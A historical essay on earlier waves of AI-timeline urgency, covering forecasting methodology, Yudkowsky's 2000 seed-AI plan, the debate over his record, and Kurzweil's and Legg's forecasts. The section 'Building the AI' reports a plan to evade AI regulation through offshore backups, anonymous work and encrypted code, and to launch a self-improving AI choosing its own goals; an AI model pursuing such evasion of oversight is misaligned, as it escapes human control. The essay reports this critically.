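# Earlier waves of urgency about AI in the AI safety community, and how they aged

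## What counts as a wave of urgency, and how to judge one afterwards

Several times since the late 1990s, people who worry about advanced AI have come to believe that it might arrive within about a decade, and have rearranged their work, their money and sometimes their private lives in response. A *wave of urgency* is a period when many people in one community come to expect advanced AI soon and act differently because of it. A professor who tells a reporter that thinking machines are ten years off but carries on with the same research has only made a forecast. *Premature urgency* means making sacrifices because one expects advanced AI by a date that then passes without it. *Complacency* is the opposite error of failing to prepare for something near because one believes it is distant.

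The community grew out of internet mailing lists. Muehlhauser (2016), in a study of past AI forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, describes a fairly tight-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s on lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4. They discussed transhumanism (using technology to take people beyond their biological limits) and the singularity (the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the unpredictable change that follows). One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI) with Brian and Sabine Atkins in July 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, SIAI's official purpose until 2006 was to create a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". In 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

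Yudkowsky's blog posts from 2006 onwards led to LessWrong, the forum of the "rationalists", who try to reason better and act on the results. In the 2010s this circle increasingly overlapped with effective altruism, a movement for doing as much good as possible with one's money and career. Bigger institutions followed. OpenAI started in 2015, and Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) made AI safety a focus in 2016. By 2021, when a group that had left OpenAI set up Anthropic, some of the people worried about advanced AI were building it.

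### Dates and definitions

A *timeline* is a person's estimate of when AI of a stated level will arrive. Ideally it gives a probability for each date, though few do. A *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks AI is as likely as not to have arrived. A *target date* is the date by which a project aims to finish, which its author may not think is the most likely one. SIAI's early talk of 2010 was about a target date. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) make much the same distinction in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* when they separate timeline predictions from plans. They treat a plan as a conditional claim that an approach will work if someone decides to carry it out.

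AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work humans can. Definitions differ enough that Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term. She writes "human-level AI" because the vaguer phrase at least prompts people to ask "human-level at what?" Muehlhauser (2016), in a companion study of AI timelines, gave a detailed definition instead. The machine must match the median paid worker in 95 per cent of the occupations on the US government's list, after at most six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Someone interested in unemployment would want a far lower cost ceiling, and so would be forecasting a different date.

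Open Philanthropy's term *transformative AI* describes AI by its effects. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defines it as AI that brings about a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. AI could do that by greatly speeding up a few sciences while lacking many abilities that any adult has, so transformative AI might come well before AGI. As *Defining and unpacking transformative AI* points out, some writers use the term more loosely, for change on the scale of electricity. Because definitions vary, two people can agree on every fact about AI in a given year and still disagree about whether an old forecast came true.

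### What a passed date refutes

The forecast "AI by 2010" could be marked false on the first day of 2011, but most forecasts are harder to judge. A forecaster whose median date was 2020 gave even odds that AI would not arrive by then, so its absence was about as surprising as losing a coin toss.

Forecasts that give an event a low probability are even harder to judge. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within twenty years at 10 per cent or more, which Open Philanthropy later phrased as at least 10 per cent by 2036. Its absence in any year before then can't refute the forecast, and its absence through 2036 would be only weak evidence against it. Suppose the forecast was exactly 10 per cent and a sceptic said 1 per cent. If transformative AI doesn't arrive in that time, Karnofsky will have given that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the sceptic 0.99, so an onlooker should shift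 the odds towards the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1, the ratio of the two. If it does arrive, the odds should shift towards Karnofsky by a factor of ten.

The remedy is to judge such forecasts in batches. If someone makes fifty independent claims at 10 per cent, about five should come true. If none does, the forecaster was overconfident, since the chance of that happening with accurate probabilities is about half of one per cent. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored a set of AI forecasts for bias and accuracy in this way. The method doesn't carry over easily to AGI forecasts, because they all concern one event and are often not independent. If twenty members of a mailing list accept the same argument, their forecasts are closer to one forecast than to twenty. Interim predictions, such as what computers will do in five years, help a little because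 they can be checked sooner.

Many people never gave a numerical forecast. In December 2025, LessWrong users argued over whether Open Philanthropy's old timelines or Yudkowsky's had aged worse. One contributor to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* wrote that in 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy had given a median of 2050 for transformative AI, whereas Yudkowsky had, as far as the contributor knew, never made an official timeline prediction. In 2017 he did make an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030. A median for one event is hard to compare with a bet on another, and the person who published the median runs most of the risk of looking foolish.

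### Three tests

Arguments about old alarms tend to run three questions together:

1. Was the forecast accurate?
2. Was the action reasonable, given the belief?
3. Did the action achieve anything?

A wave can pass some of these tests and fail others, in any combination. MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades* (2013) gives an example from outside AI. Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish chemist who worked out in the 1890s that burning coal would warm the planet, expected the warming to benefit humanity. Someone who believed him and burned more coal for humanitarian reasons would have passed the second test and done harm.

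The second test depends less on the size of the probability than on what people give up by acting and how long preparation takes. According to Toner, the old case for starting early needed only a real chance of very advanced AI within ten or twenty years, since safety research and international agreement might themselves take decades. She thinks both this case and the reply to it ("no it won't, so that would be a waste of time") were sensible positions to argue over. But a belief that justifies one action may not justify another, so a one-in-ten chance may be enough reason to fund a research group but not to empty a pension.

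Hindsight distorts the first test in particular, because a forecast can be badly wrong and still have been the best one available. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) find in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which launched AI as a field, was wildly inaccurate but would have looked like the most reliable estimate of its time. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider whom the field disliked, turned out to be far nearer the truth. By contrast, MIRI judged that the mathematician Norbert Wiener's medium-term fears about automation were naive, and that better habits of reasoning would probably have improved them even then.

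Muehlhauser tried to correct for hindsight by asking what he himself would have believed in the 1960s. He thinks that if he had studied the question for fewer than fifteen hours, mostly by talking to optimists, he could easily have shared their enthusiasm. If he had spent more than forty hours and seriously attempted an estimate, he thinks he would probably have sided with the doubters. One doubter was John Pierce of Bell Labs. At a 1961 panel, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, told Pierce that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false", and Pierce replied that he was not at all converted. Still, Muehlhauser concedes that he can't read Dreyfus without knowing how the next fifty years went.

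Past forecasts are also hard to judge because people tend to remember the bold ones and sometimes exaggerate them. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser notes that the article also got Alan Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do" within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in some manual and service jobs.

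Less striking views are less likely to be recorded. *Publication biases toward shorter predictions*, by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, suggests this is partly because people mostly volunteer beliefs they think others don't share. When Donald Michie surveyed 67 computer scientists in 1972, 42 per cent put adult human-level computing more than fifty years away and only 27 per cent put it within twenty. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, surveys give median dates about a decade later than public statements by similar people, though the groups are only roughly matched. A wave reconstructed from its surviving blog posts will therefore look more unanimous than it was.

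### The general record of AI forecasts

Armstrong and Sotala used 257 predictions about AI, made since 1950, that SIAI researchers had collected. Ninety-five of them gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster had given a range. Gaps of fifty years between expert predictions were common. About a third of the predictions labelled expert gave a date 16 to 25 years after they were written, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Only 12 of 55 dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so the data did not support the popular theory that forecasters place AI just before they die.

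They were not surprised by this, because experts do well at repeated tasks with quick feedback, and forecasting the first human-level AI offers neither. Muehlhauser adds a plausible explanation for the clustering. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say ten to fifty years, because anything sooner looks reckless and anything later looks overconfident. He also estimated by eye, from a chart of past forecasts, that the median predicted date had moved about a year later with each passing year.

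One of Armstrong and Sotala's findings has to go. They reported that experts and non-experts gave indistinguishable predictions, and repeated it in 2014. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, went looking for the column in their spreadsheet that marked who was an expert and found that there wasn't one. They had apparently misread a column recording how each person had arrived at a date, in which "expert authority" was one possible entry. Ray Kurzweil and several others therefore stood on both sides of the supposed divide. Armstrong supplied new figures by group, and AI Impacts computed median dates from an edited version of the same data:

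| Group | Expect AI in 10–25 years (Grace) | Expect AI after more than 75 years (Grace) | Median date, predictions since 2000 (AI Impacts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups are tiny (six futurists and six "others" since 2000), but the ordering makes sense. At the median, people who set out to build AGI expect it 18 years sooner than their colleagues in ordinary AI research. They may know something their colleagues don't, or optimism may have drawn them to the work, and we can't tell which from these numbers. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title as Grace's, accepted the correction but argued that a general distrust of expert timelines is still justified, because the wide disagreement, the failed predictions and the research on expertise don't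 depend on the faulty column. That seems right, but the data no longer justify treating an AI researcher's date as no better than a journalist's.

Muehlhauser read the histories to judge whether the failure of earlier forecasts should lower confidence in today's, and found fewer false alarms than is commonly believed. Hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973. After that, few experts discussed it as a medium-term prospect, in part because the earlier failure had embarrassed the field. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that captured a specialist's rules for one narrow job, and the collection of forecasts holds only three dated predictions of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. He also warned against relying on that collection at all, because about 70 per cent of its forecasts come from the first AI scientists, the 1990s futurists, and one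 blogger's interviews of 2011–2012. In 2016, his own 70 per cent interval for the time until human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years.

Karnofsky thought researchers' claims should be discounted somewhat, because people are generally too enthusiastic about their own field, but he saw only one real episode of overestimation and didn't think that was enough to overturn a 10 per cent estimate. This is a fair argument about academic AI researchers. It applies much less to the futurists of the mailing lists and their successors, who kept naming early dates after the academics had grown careful, so their record needs to be checked separately, case by case.

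The yardstick for that is AI as of late 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks a model completes half the time, counted in the time a skilled human would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the point past which METR no longer trusts its current tasks to give a reliable reading. Forecasts still differ widely. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, takes the trend to suggest a median of three years to AGI, though its author expects the pace to slow. Some people outside these circles expect a much longer wait. A commenter on Toner's essay, writing before this year's models, described a room of computational physicists who laughed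 when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them, and answered "not in our lifetimes".

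## The plan for a singularity by 2010, 1996–2003

The earliest wave involved few people, and one of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, wrote most of its surviving documents. He finished the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity" in November 1996, at seventeen, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. A mailing-list message from the same month, *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (1996), pointed readers to the essay and gave a short case for a singularity in about 2025.

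The calculation behind that date is easy to reconstruct. The message put the human brain at about 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of the day at 10¹², a gap of 100,000 times, or between sixteen and seventeen doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, machines would close the gap in about 25 years, near the end of 2021. Computers would then do the research. The first doubling after that would take 18 months, but each doubling would make the researchers twice as fast, so the next would take nine months and the one after that four and a half. The series 18 + 9 + 4.5 + … adds up to 36 months, so in theory computing power would become infinite around the end of 2024. The sender admitted that the argument, as summarised, was "totally implausible".

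Yudkowsky soon wanted to do more than extrapolate. By his own account, in the early hours of 28 April 1999 he saw how a new programming language he was designing could lead to a program that improves itself, and from there to the singularity. He published the plan on 1 January 2000, when he was twenty.

### Why AI had to come first

Yudkowsky's *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) begins its argument with molecular nanotechnology, an idea made popular by the engineer Eric Drexler, in which machines build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. Yudkowsky expected its invention to lead quickly to nuclear war, war with nanotechnological weapons, or something worse. He thought the Cold War had stayed cold because nuclear weapons have built-in limitations, which nanoweapons would lack. He admitted the exact course of events was hard to picture, but he expected powerful organisations to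 rush into military uses and try blackmail or outright attack, while individuals inside and outside them tried to seize control.

He saw no stable way of living with such weapons. He thought civilisation would keep changing until people either destroyed themselves or created better minds, and that if a war left survivors, their descendants would face the same choice. So the goal was to create at least one mind beyond the human level, powerful enough to prevent catastrophe.

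There were several conceivable routes to such a mind. To choose between them, Yudkowsky estimated when each technology would arrive if the world carried on at its current pace and none of the others came first:

| Technology | Arrival at the current pace |
|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier |
| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link mind and computer | 2020 |
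| People with brains modified in childhood | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind onto a computer) | 2040 |

On these figures, AI would arrive about ten years too late, but it was easy to invest in and fairly easy to speed up. Uploading was thirty years behind and much harder to speed up. He therefore proposed building a seed AI, a program that starts out less intelligent than a human and repeatedly redesigns itself. His best example was Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design. The seed AI had to be ready by 2010, preferably by 2005.

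Yudkowsky had fallback plans in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. The best was to design a seed AI in advance that would make up for crude programming with the enormous computing power nanotechnology would provide. Failing that, someone might use nanodevices to enhance a human brain, taking fewer safety precautions if necessary. He even proposed an "Australian Backup Initiative" to preserve knowledge of AI through a nuclear war.

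Yudkowsky first gave a 95 per cent chance that nanotechnology would arrive between 2002 and 2020, with 2012 as the even-odds date. After reports of breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. He described the danger in words rather than numbers. He thought most of the Earth's population would probably be casualties and saw a "significant probability" that humanity would die out. "Staring into the Singularity" was more emphatic, referring to "the virtual certainty of deliberate misuse" in a 1999 passage that Ben Garfinkel quotes in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022).

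The Plan's 30 per cent chance of "nanowar" comes from an invented example of how to choose between two actions. The first action leads to nanowar with probability 0.30 and to a singularity with probability 0.50. The second leads to them with probabilities of 0.20 and 0.45. If a singularity is worth 1 and any outcome besides these two is worth 0, the second action is better whenever nanowar is worth less than −0.5. Yudkowsky said he never did this arithmetic in practice, because estimating the quantities to within a factor of ten was enough to make the choice clear.

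The whole argument depends on the gap between 2010 and 2020, and Yudkowsky conceded that he hadn't explained where those dates came from. He also assumed that a superhuman AI would be a good thing to have, and he treated nanotechnology, but not AI, as something that might kill everyone. His seed AI would improve itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next", and he thought humanity couldn't be picky about what kind of singularity it got.

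### How the deadline became a forecast

Yudkowsky wrote in the Plan that 2010 was the probable deadline for getting ahead of more destructive technologies, but "not the most likely date" for a singularity. He allowed that AI and nanotechnology might both develop more slowly. His announcement on the Extropians' mailing list, *SITE: The Plan to Singularity* (2000), called 2010 the target date, "assuming we get started soon". In a 2001 version of "Staring into the Singularity", he wrote that he didn't "project" a date, but that he would like a singularity in 2005 and thought he would have a reasonable chance of producing one if someone gave him a hundred million dollars a year.

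In *The next 100 months* (1999), Yudkowsky posted a "hoped-for timeline" in which SIAI borrows the world's spare computing power for a day and starts a seed AI on 8 January 2008. By 9 a.m. Eastern time, the AI is rewriting itself. At 10 a.m. it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the institute's basement, and at 2 p.m. the singularity arrives, with "no time to panic". The timeline was partly a joke, but he ended by saying that this was how things ought to go. It includes the main elements of the Plan: a small group, a quiet start and a very fast finish.

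But Yudkowsky did have expectations, and they also moved earlier. He explained some years later that his real guess had been around 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened it to 2005–2020 so that a singularity outside the range did not seem very likely. In 2001, in a passage that Garfinkel also quotes, he expected SIAI's AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". The journalist Kevin Kelly later listed Yudkowsky's prediction as 2005, which was only the early end of his range.

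The most revealing document is a mailing-list exchange of January 2001. Jim Fehlinger, a reader in his late forties, remarked that Yudkowsky's date had slipped from 2035 to 2025 and now to 2008, before Fehlinger would even have paid off his mortgage. In his reply, *Re: What's in store for 2008?* (2001), Yudkowsky advised him not to count on escaping the mortgage, since the range still went up to 2020. But 2025, he wrote, was now "so ridiculously far beyond the point of expected Singularity" that Fehlinger could rely on it. He gave four reasons for the change:

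- He had worked out how to build the AI himself, on a network of ordinary computers.
- He had cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by three or four orders of magnitude. Neurons fire only about 200 times a second, so he thought the brain needed its huge parallel capacity mainly to make up for being slow.
- Nanotechnology had moved much faster than he expected, and so, to a lesser extent, had cognitive science and commercial AI.
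- He had stopped asking how likely he was ever to collect a state pension, and had started asking when he would need to do something if he wanted to do it before the singularity.

At one doubling every eighteen months, needing three or four orders of magnitude less computing power brings the date forward by fifteen to twenty years. That by itself moves 2025 to between 2005 and 2010. The lower estimate rested on an argument about neurons, and no computer had yet shown human-level intelligence with so little power. The last reason bears only on when to act and isn't evidence about AI, but Yudkowsky gave it as a reason to expect the singularity sooner.

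So the defence that 2010 was only a target works for the Plan but not for the message to Fehlinger, written a year later. That message made a confident forecast with a date, 2025, that has now passed. Of the three dates Fehlinger remembered, only 2035, the first one Yudkowsky abandoned, is still in the future. Vernor Vinge, the novelist and mathematician who had done most to popularise the idea of the singularity, was more cautious. He said in 1993 that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) gives the same range, which has not yet ended.

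### Building the AI

At first Yudkowsky wanted to start an industry. He argued in the Plan that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget, and that a team working alone would exhaust itself writing and testing a few simple algorithms. He therefore proposed that volunteers write a free core program, Aicore, much as they had written the operating system Linux. Businesses would use it to debug and maintain their software, and would improve it for profit. Researchers would eventually use the improved parts in a seed AI.

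He thought that about $100,000 would get the work started and $300,000 would keep it going for three years, enough to pay two programmers. If no money came, he knew of at least three people who might help part-time, and he expected to be very part-time himself soon.

SIAI set out in July 2000 to build the AI. By 1 September, according to Timelines Wiki, Yudkowsky had marked large parts of the Plan obsolete. In a new note at the top, he wrote that an AI industry might be unnecessary and that a private research team would design the seed AI in three stages. Within eight months of ruling out this approach as beyond any realistic budget, he had made it the official one. He attributed the change largely to a better understanding of seed AI and referred readers to the second version of his own design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. He kept the open-source scheme as a fallback in case the problem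 proved harder than he now expected.

Flare, the new programming language, did no better than the industry. Its programs and data would share one flexible format that people and other programs could easily annotate, which Yudkowsky believed was closer to how people think. In the Plan he confessed to "aggravated vaporware" because he had half a megabyte of notes on Flare but no finished design. SIAI formally launched the project in July 2001 under Dmitriy Myshkin. According to the project's documentation, Flare would solve problems that no other language realistically could. SIAI cancelled it in 2003.

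SIAI never assembled a team. In April 2003 Yudkowsky was still telling the SL4 list that the institute needed an executive director and bright programmers. He also mentioned plans for a book on rationality that might attract them.

In the Plan, Yudkowsky didn't expect the United States to ban AI research, but he wanted supporters to fight any attempt to regulate it, and to evade the rules if they lost. He suggested keeping backups in several offshore locations and being ready to move the project to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a complete ban threatened, the programmers could work anonymously and submit encrypted code. He had already dropped an earlier idea of running the final program across the internet, mainly because it would attract public and official opposition. In 2023, by contrast, he publicly called for a halt to advanced AI development.

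### From hurrying AI to making it safe

Yudkowsky's early trust in AI rested on a dilemma. If real moral values exist, a superintelligence will probably discover them. If none exist, a ruined world is no worse than a thriving one. Either way, there seemed to be no reason to build in any particular goals. But a mind can work out what is right without wanting to do it. In December 1998, when Yudkowsky argued on the Extropians' list for letting a superintelligence choose its own morality, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who later wrote *Superintelligence*, replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally.

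Yudkowsky took years to accept the point. By the middle of 2001 he had written *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a long treatise on the design needed for a benevolent AI. It stressed that an AI's psychology could differ from a human's in ways that depended on its designers. That was a large step away from letting the AI decide what to do next. But in *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he describes a younger self who grudgingly admitted that other scenarios were growing more likely, yet kept repairing his strategy and finding new justifications "for just the same plan he pursued before".

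According to a summary in *SEQ RERUN: My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky finally saw his mistake when he imagined an *optimisation process*, meaning anything that reliably steers the world towards some outcomes rather than others. Natural selection is an example, and it has no moral sense. Once he thought of a superintelligence as an extremely powerful optimisation process, he had no reason to expect it to follow human morality unless someone had designed it to. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the whole change to roughly 2000–2003, with a "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003. He titled another of his 2008 essays about these years *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*.

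This made the Plan's own reasoning an argument against it. If most powerful AIs would be indifferent to people, then building one in a hurry could itself destroy the world, and a deadline of 2010 was a reason to be afraid. SIAI still hoped for years afterwards to build a safe AI itself. But the reversal concerned what a superhuman AI would do, and had little bearing on when one might arrive.

### Dates, decisions and results

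Yudkowsky's forecasts did badly. Nobody had built Drexler's kind of nanotechnology by 2020, so Yudkowsky's 95 per cent interval for it missed, and his range for the singularity missed too. He can't attribute the nanotechnology miss to an intervention, because the date assumed that the world would carry on as it was. The two misses count for less than two independent ones would, since fast nanotechnology was among his reasons for expecting the singularity soon. Others were optimistic too. Drexler was quoted in 1995 as expecting nanotechnology in 2015, and Yudkowsky's estimates were mostly a few years earlier than those of people who were already enthusiasts.

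It is harder to say whether the decisions made sense. Someone who really expected nanotechnological war within ten years, and saw superhuman AI as the only lasting protection, had good reason to hurry, and little money was at stake. But Yudkowsky's first planning rule was "Don't toast the planet", and he applied it to nanotechnology without asking whether his own AI might break it. The offshore backups and plans to go underground would also have been hard to undo, because a group that evades the law because of a predicted date can't easily regain the authorities' trust once that date has passed.

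By his later views, it was fortunate that the project failed. If the 2000 design had worked, SIAI would have switched on a self-improving machine without knowing what it would try to do. Premature urgency usually wastes money and damages reputations, but in this case it could have done far more harm if the forecast had been right.

The plan produced no AI and no programming language, but it left behind an institute, a few mailing lists and a founder who had spent several years thinking about superhuman AI when hardly anyone else took it seriously. The later AI safety work of SIAI and its successor MIRI grew out of these. That is a real result, though nobody had planned it in 2000 and the plan's dates were still wrong.

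### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, drew attention to these documents again in 2022. Yudkowsky had just published an essay known as "Death with Dignity". By Garfinkel's summary, it claimed that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. The essay alarmed many readers, and Garfinkel thought many of them were giving too much weight to Yudkowsky's reputation. He wanted people to defer to Yudkowsky no more than to any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject.

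His two clearest examples come from this first wave. They are Yudkowsky's forecast that nanotechnology would soon cause human extinction, and his belief that a small team could build superhuman AI by about 2010. The critic admitted that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote the nanotechnology essay, but counted it anyway because Yudkowsky had thought hard about the subject and because the belief closely resembled his later one about AI. In both cases, Yudkowsky was far more confident than most people that a new technology would soon bring disaster.

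Garfinkel added later cases that he considered more disputable. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with little computing power. Their AI would then rewrite itself, and he thought it at least plausible that world output could grow by twenty orders of magnitude in not much more than a week. Garfinkel objected that recent progress had depended on huge amounts of computing power and data. This also counts against the argument about slow neurons that Yudkowsky had used in 2001. Garfinkel added that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at around 50 per cent, based on arguments that still had important gaps.

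Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He also complained that Yudkowsky's public accounts of his early errors explain why he was slow to worry about AI but don't address overconfident forecasting. The 2008 essays largely support this complaint, since they discuss a mistaken view of minds and morals and barely mention 2010.

One commenter answered that the nanotechnology forecast was like something out of an old school essay, and that every leading figure in effective altruism had surely said something sillier at that age. Yudkowsky has disowned everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier, describing it as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel was not persuaded, arguing that few people of that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within ten years, start an organisation to prevent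 it and give it years of their working lives. He seems right, because a belief that someone has rearranged his life around is better evidence of his judgement than a passing opinion is.

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer who had followed SL4 since about 2003, agreed with some of Garfinkel's criticisms but thought others misread the record. He had found the premise of Flare ludicrous at the time, but he said almost no work ever went into it, so it was a poor measure of what SIAI was doing. He also defended Yudkowsky's early theories of general intelligence, saying Yudkowsky had never claimed that other methods, such as neural networks, couldn't produce AI, only that they would be extremely dangerous when they did. Garfinkel replied that nobody seemed to have built anything important on those theories since. The successor theory, which Yudkowsky was still describing in 2005 as a way for a very small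 team to create AI, had apparently produced nothing important either.

Gwern argued more broadly that far more researchers now take the danger seriously than in the 1990s, when Yudkowsky was nearly alone in pressing it. Another commenter disputed part of the credit, citing Bostrom's 1998 message. Garfinkel agreed that the shift in opinion counted in Yudkowsky's favour but thought it showed little about whether his estimates were right. For example, someone in 2020 might have put the chance of nuclear war within five years at 50 per cent. Other people raised their estimates after Russia invaded Ukraine, but not nearly that far, so the early forecaster could still have been badly overconfident.

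The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the opposing case in general terms. He wrote that breaking new ground is very different from forecasting next year's events, and that "a mixed track record is the price of entry". In his view, people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never made large claims. Ngo accepted that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. But he thought deferring to someone is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and for that he would follow the general direction of Yudkowsky's views ahead of almost anyone's.

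Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that people making decisions also need accurate probabilities. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put doom from AI at 99.99 per cent. If that were right, preventing an engineered pandemic from wiping out humanity would matter in only one case in 10,000, because AI would kill everyone in the rest. If the probability were below 50 per cent, it would matter in most cases. Ngo replied that nobody should adopt such figures literally, and that it was better to scale down Yudkowsky's confidence and then consider what to do in light of his whole outlook. Similarly, in the first wave, a reader in 2000 could have learned something valuable from Yudkowsky's idea that self-improving AI deserved study, but would have been wrong to plan around his dates.

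Garfinkel later conceded that his post had not properly supported its central claim about how much people should defer to Yudkowsky. He thought he should either have defended that claim or offered his examples only as evidence about Yudkowsky's reliability. He also thought he should have explained where the examples came from. A few years earlier, while reading old papers and mailing lists, he had formed the impression that some dramatic and confident belief about technology guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. He chose the examples that came to mind, then realised he couldn't show they were representative. In hindsight, he would have qualified or dropped an example about the mathematics of rational choice and narrowed another about how suddenly AI would advance.

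He still held that the record suggests a substantial bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions. The evidence up to 2003 supports him, and the message to Fehlinger is stronger evidence than anything in the Plan. It is much less certain that the bias lasted, because people were still debating his later examples in 2022, and he had picked them to make a point. Yudkowsky's 2017 even-odds bet on the world ending by 2030 at least has a known settlement date.

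## Dated forecasts and the race to build AI first, 2003–2013

As Yudkowsky lost faith in his early plans, others in and around his circle were publishing their own dated forecasts. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, extrapolated the falling price of computing power into the 2040s. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher and, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ben Goertzel* (2020), a former director of research at MIRI, believed about ten years would be enough if people tried hard. Shane Legg, a computer scientist who had won SIAI's $10,000 Canadian prize, based his forecast on supercomputer speeds and what he was learning about the brain.

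### Kurzweil's billionfold threshold

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil expected a machine to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it in writing could not tell it from a human. He put the singularity at about 2045. AI Impacts, in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, reconstructs his calculation of the second date roughly as follows:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
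2. The world will then spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing, or a billion times $1,000, so each year's new machines will add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second.
3. All living human brains together also manage about 10²⁶.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second by itself, so a year's new machines will outdo all human brains by a factor of a billion.

Kurzweil reserved "singularity" for the fourth and last step because he didn't think the changes of the early 2030s would be profound enough. AI Impacts could not see why. Adding machines equal to the whole human race every year would surely be disruptive already, so the billionfold figure makes more sense as an upper limit than as a forecast. The last step also needs about thirty doublings in about fourteen years, or one every five or six months. In the same book, Kurzweil said price-performance doubled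 once a year, so the 2045 date depends on the doublings speeding up.

He agreed that hardware alone was not enough. He expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and argued that brain scanners and databases of brain data were also improving exponentially, roughly doubling each year. But AI Impacts points out that he never turned these trends into a date for the software, so he did not show that it would be ready when the hardware was.

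Many readers found the trends convincing anyway. A writer at the Washington Monthly thought them "pretty indisputable" and said he had agreed with Kurzweil before opening the book. In July 2006, Kurzweil made the same case to AI researchers. According to Chao and Aggarwal's notes in *AAAI Fellows' Symposium* (2006), he gave a talk on why people could confidently expect AI to pass the Turing test within 25 years.

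Neither of Kurzweil's dates has arrived. The first, 2029, is the deadline for his bet with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, who wagered that no computer would pass the Turing test by then. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the terms, under which the proceeds go to charity, and IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* puts the stake at $20,000. Kurzweil may well win, but the route he expected, reverse-engineering the brain, already looks wrong. Today's language models learned from enormous quantities of text without that step.

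### Legg's distribution

Legg reviewed his predictions on his blog at the end of each year. For a decade he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. On 7 December 2009, he tried to be more precise in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009).

He started with a graph of the speed of the world's fastest computers over fifty years, measured by LINPACK, a standard test. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that exponential growth couldn't last another decade, and they had been wrong both times. He expected about 10¹⁸ operations per second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. The first forecast was nearly right. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest computer of 2020, reached a little under half that speed, and America's Frontier passed 10¹⁸ in 2022.

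Legg concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, so the remaining problem was finding the right algorithms. For this he relied on neuroscience, though more modestly than Kurzweil. Growing evidence suggested that the brain uses temporal difference learning, a method in which a system improves its predictions of reward by comparing each one with the next. Since the brain is known to work, Legg treated every such finding as a hint that narrowed the search for a design. He thought the cortex would be much harder to understand, and expected neuroscientists studying it to be of little use to AGI for at least five years. He guessed that machine learning would produce a substitute for the cortex within ten years. Most of the methods he named have since faded, but many-layered neural networks did take over the field in that decade.

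His most likely year was still 2025. The average of his distribution was 2028, because he gave some weight to the 2030s, and his 90 per cent range ran from 2018 to 2036.

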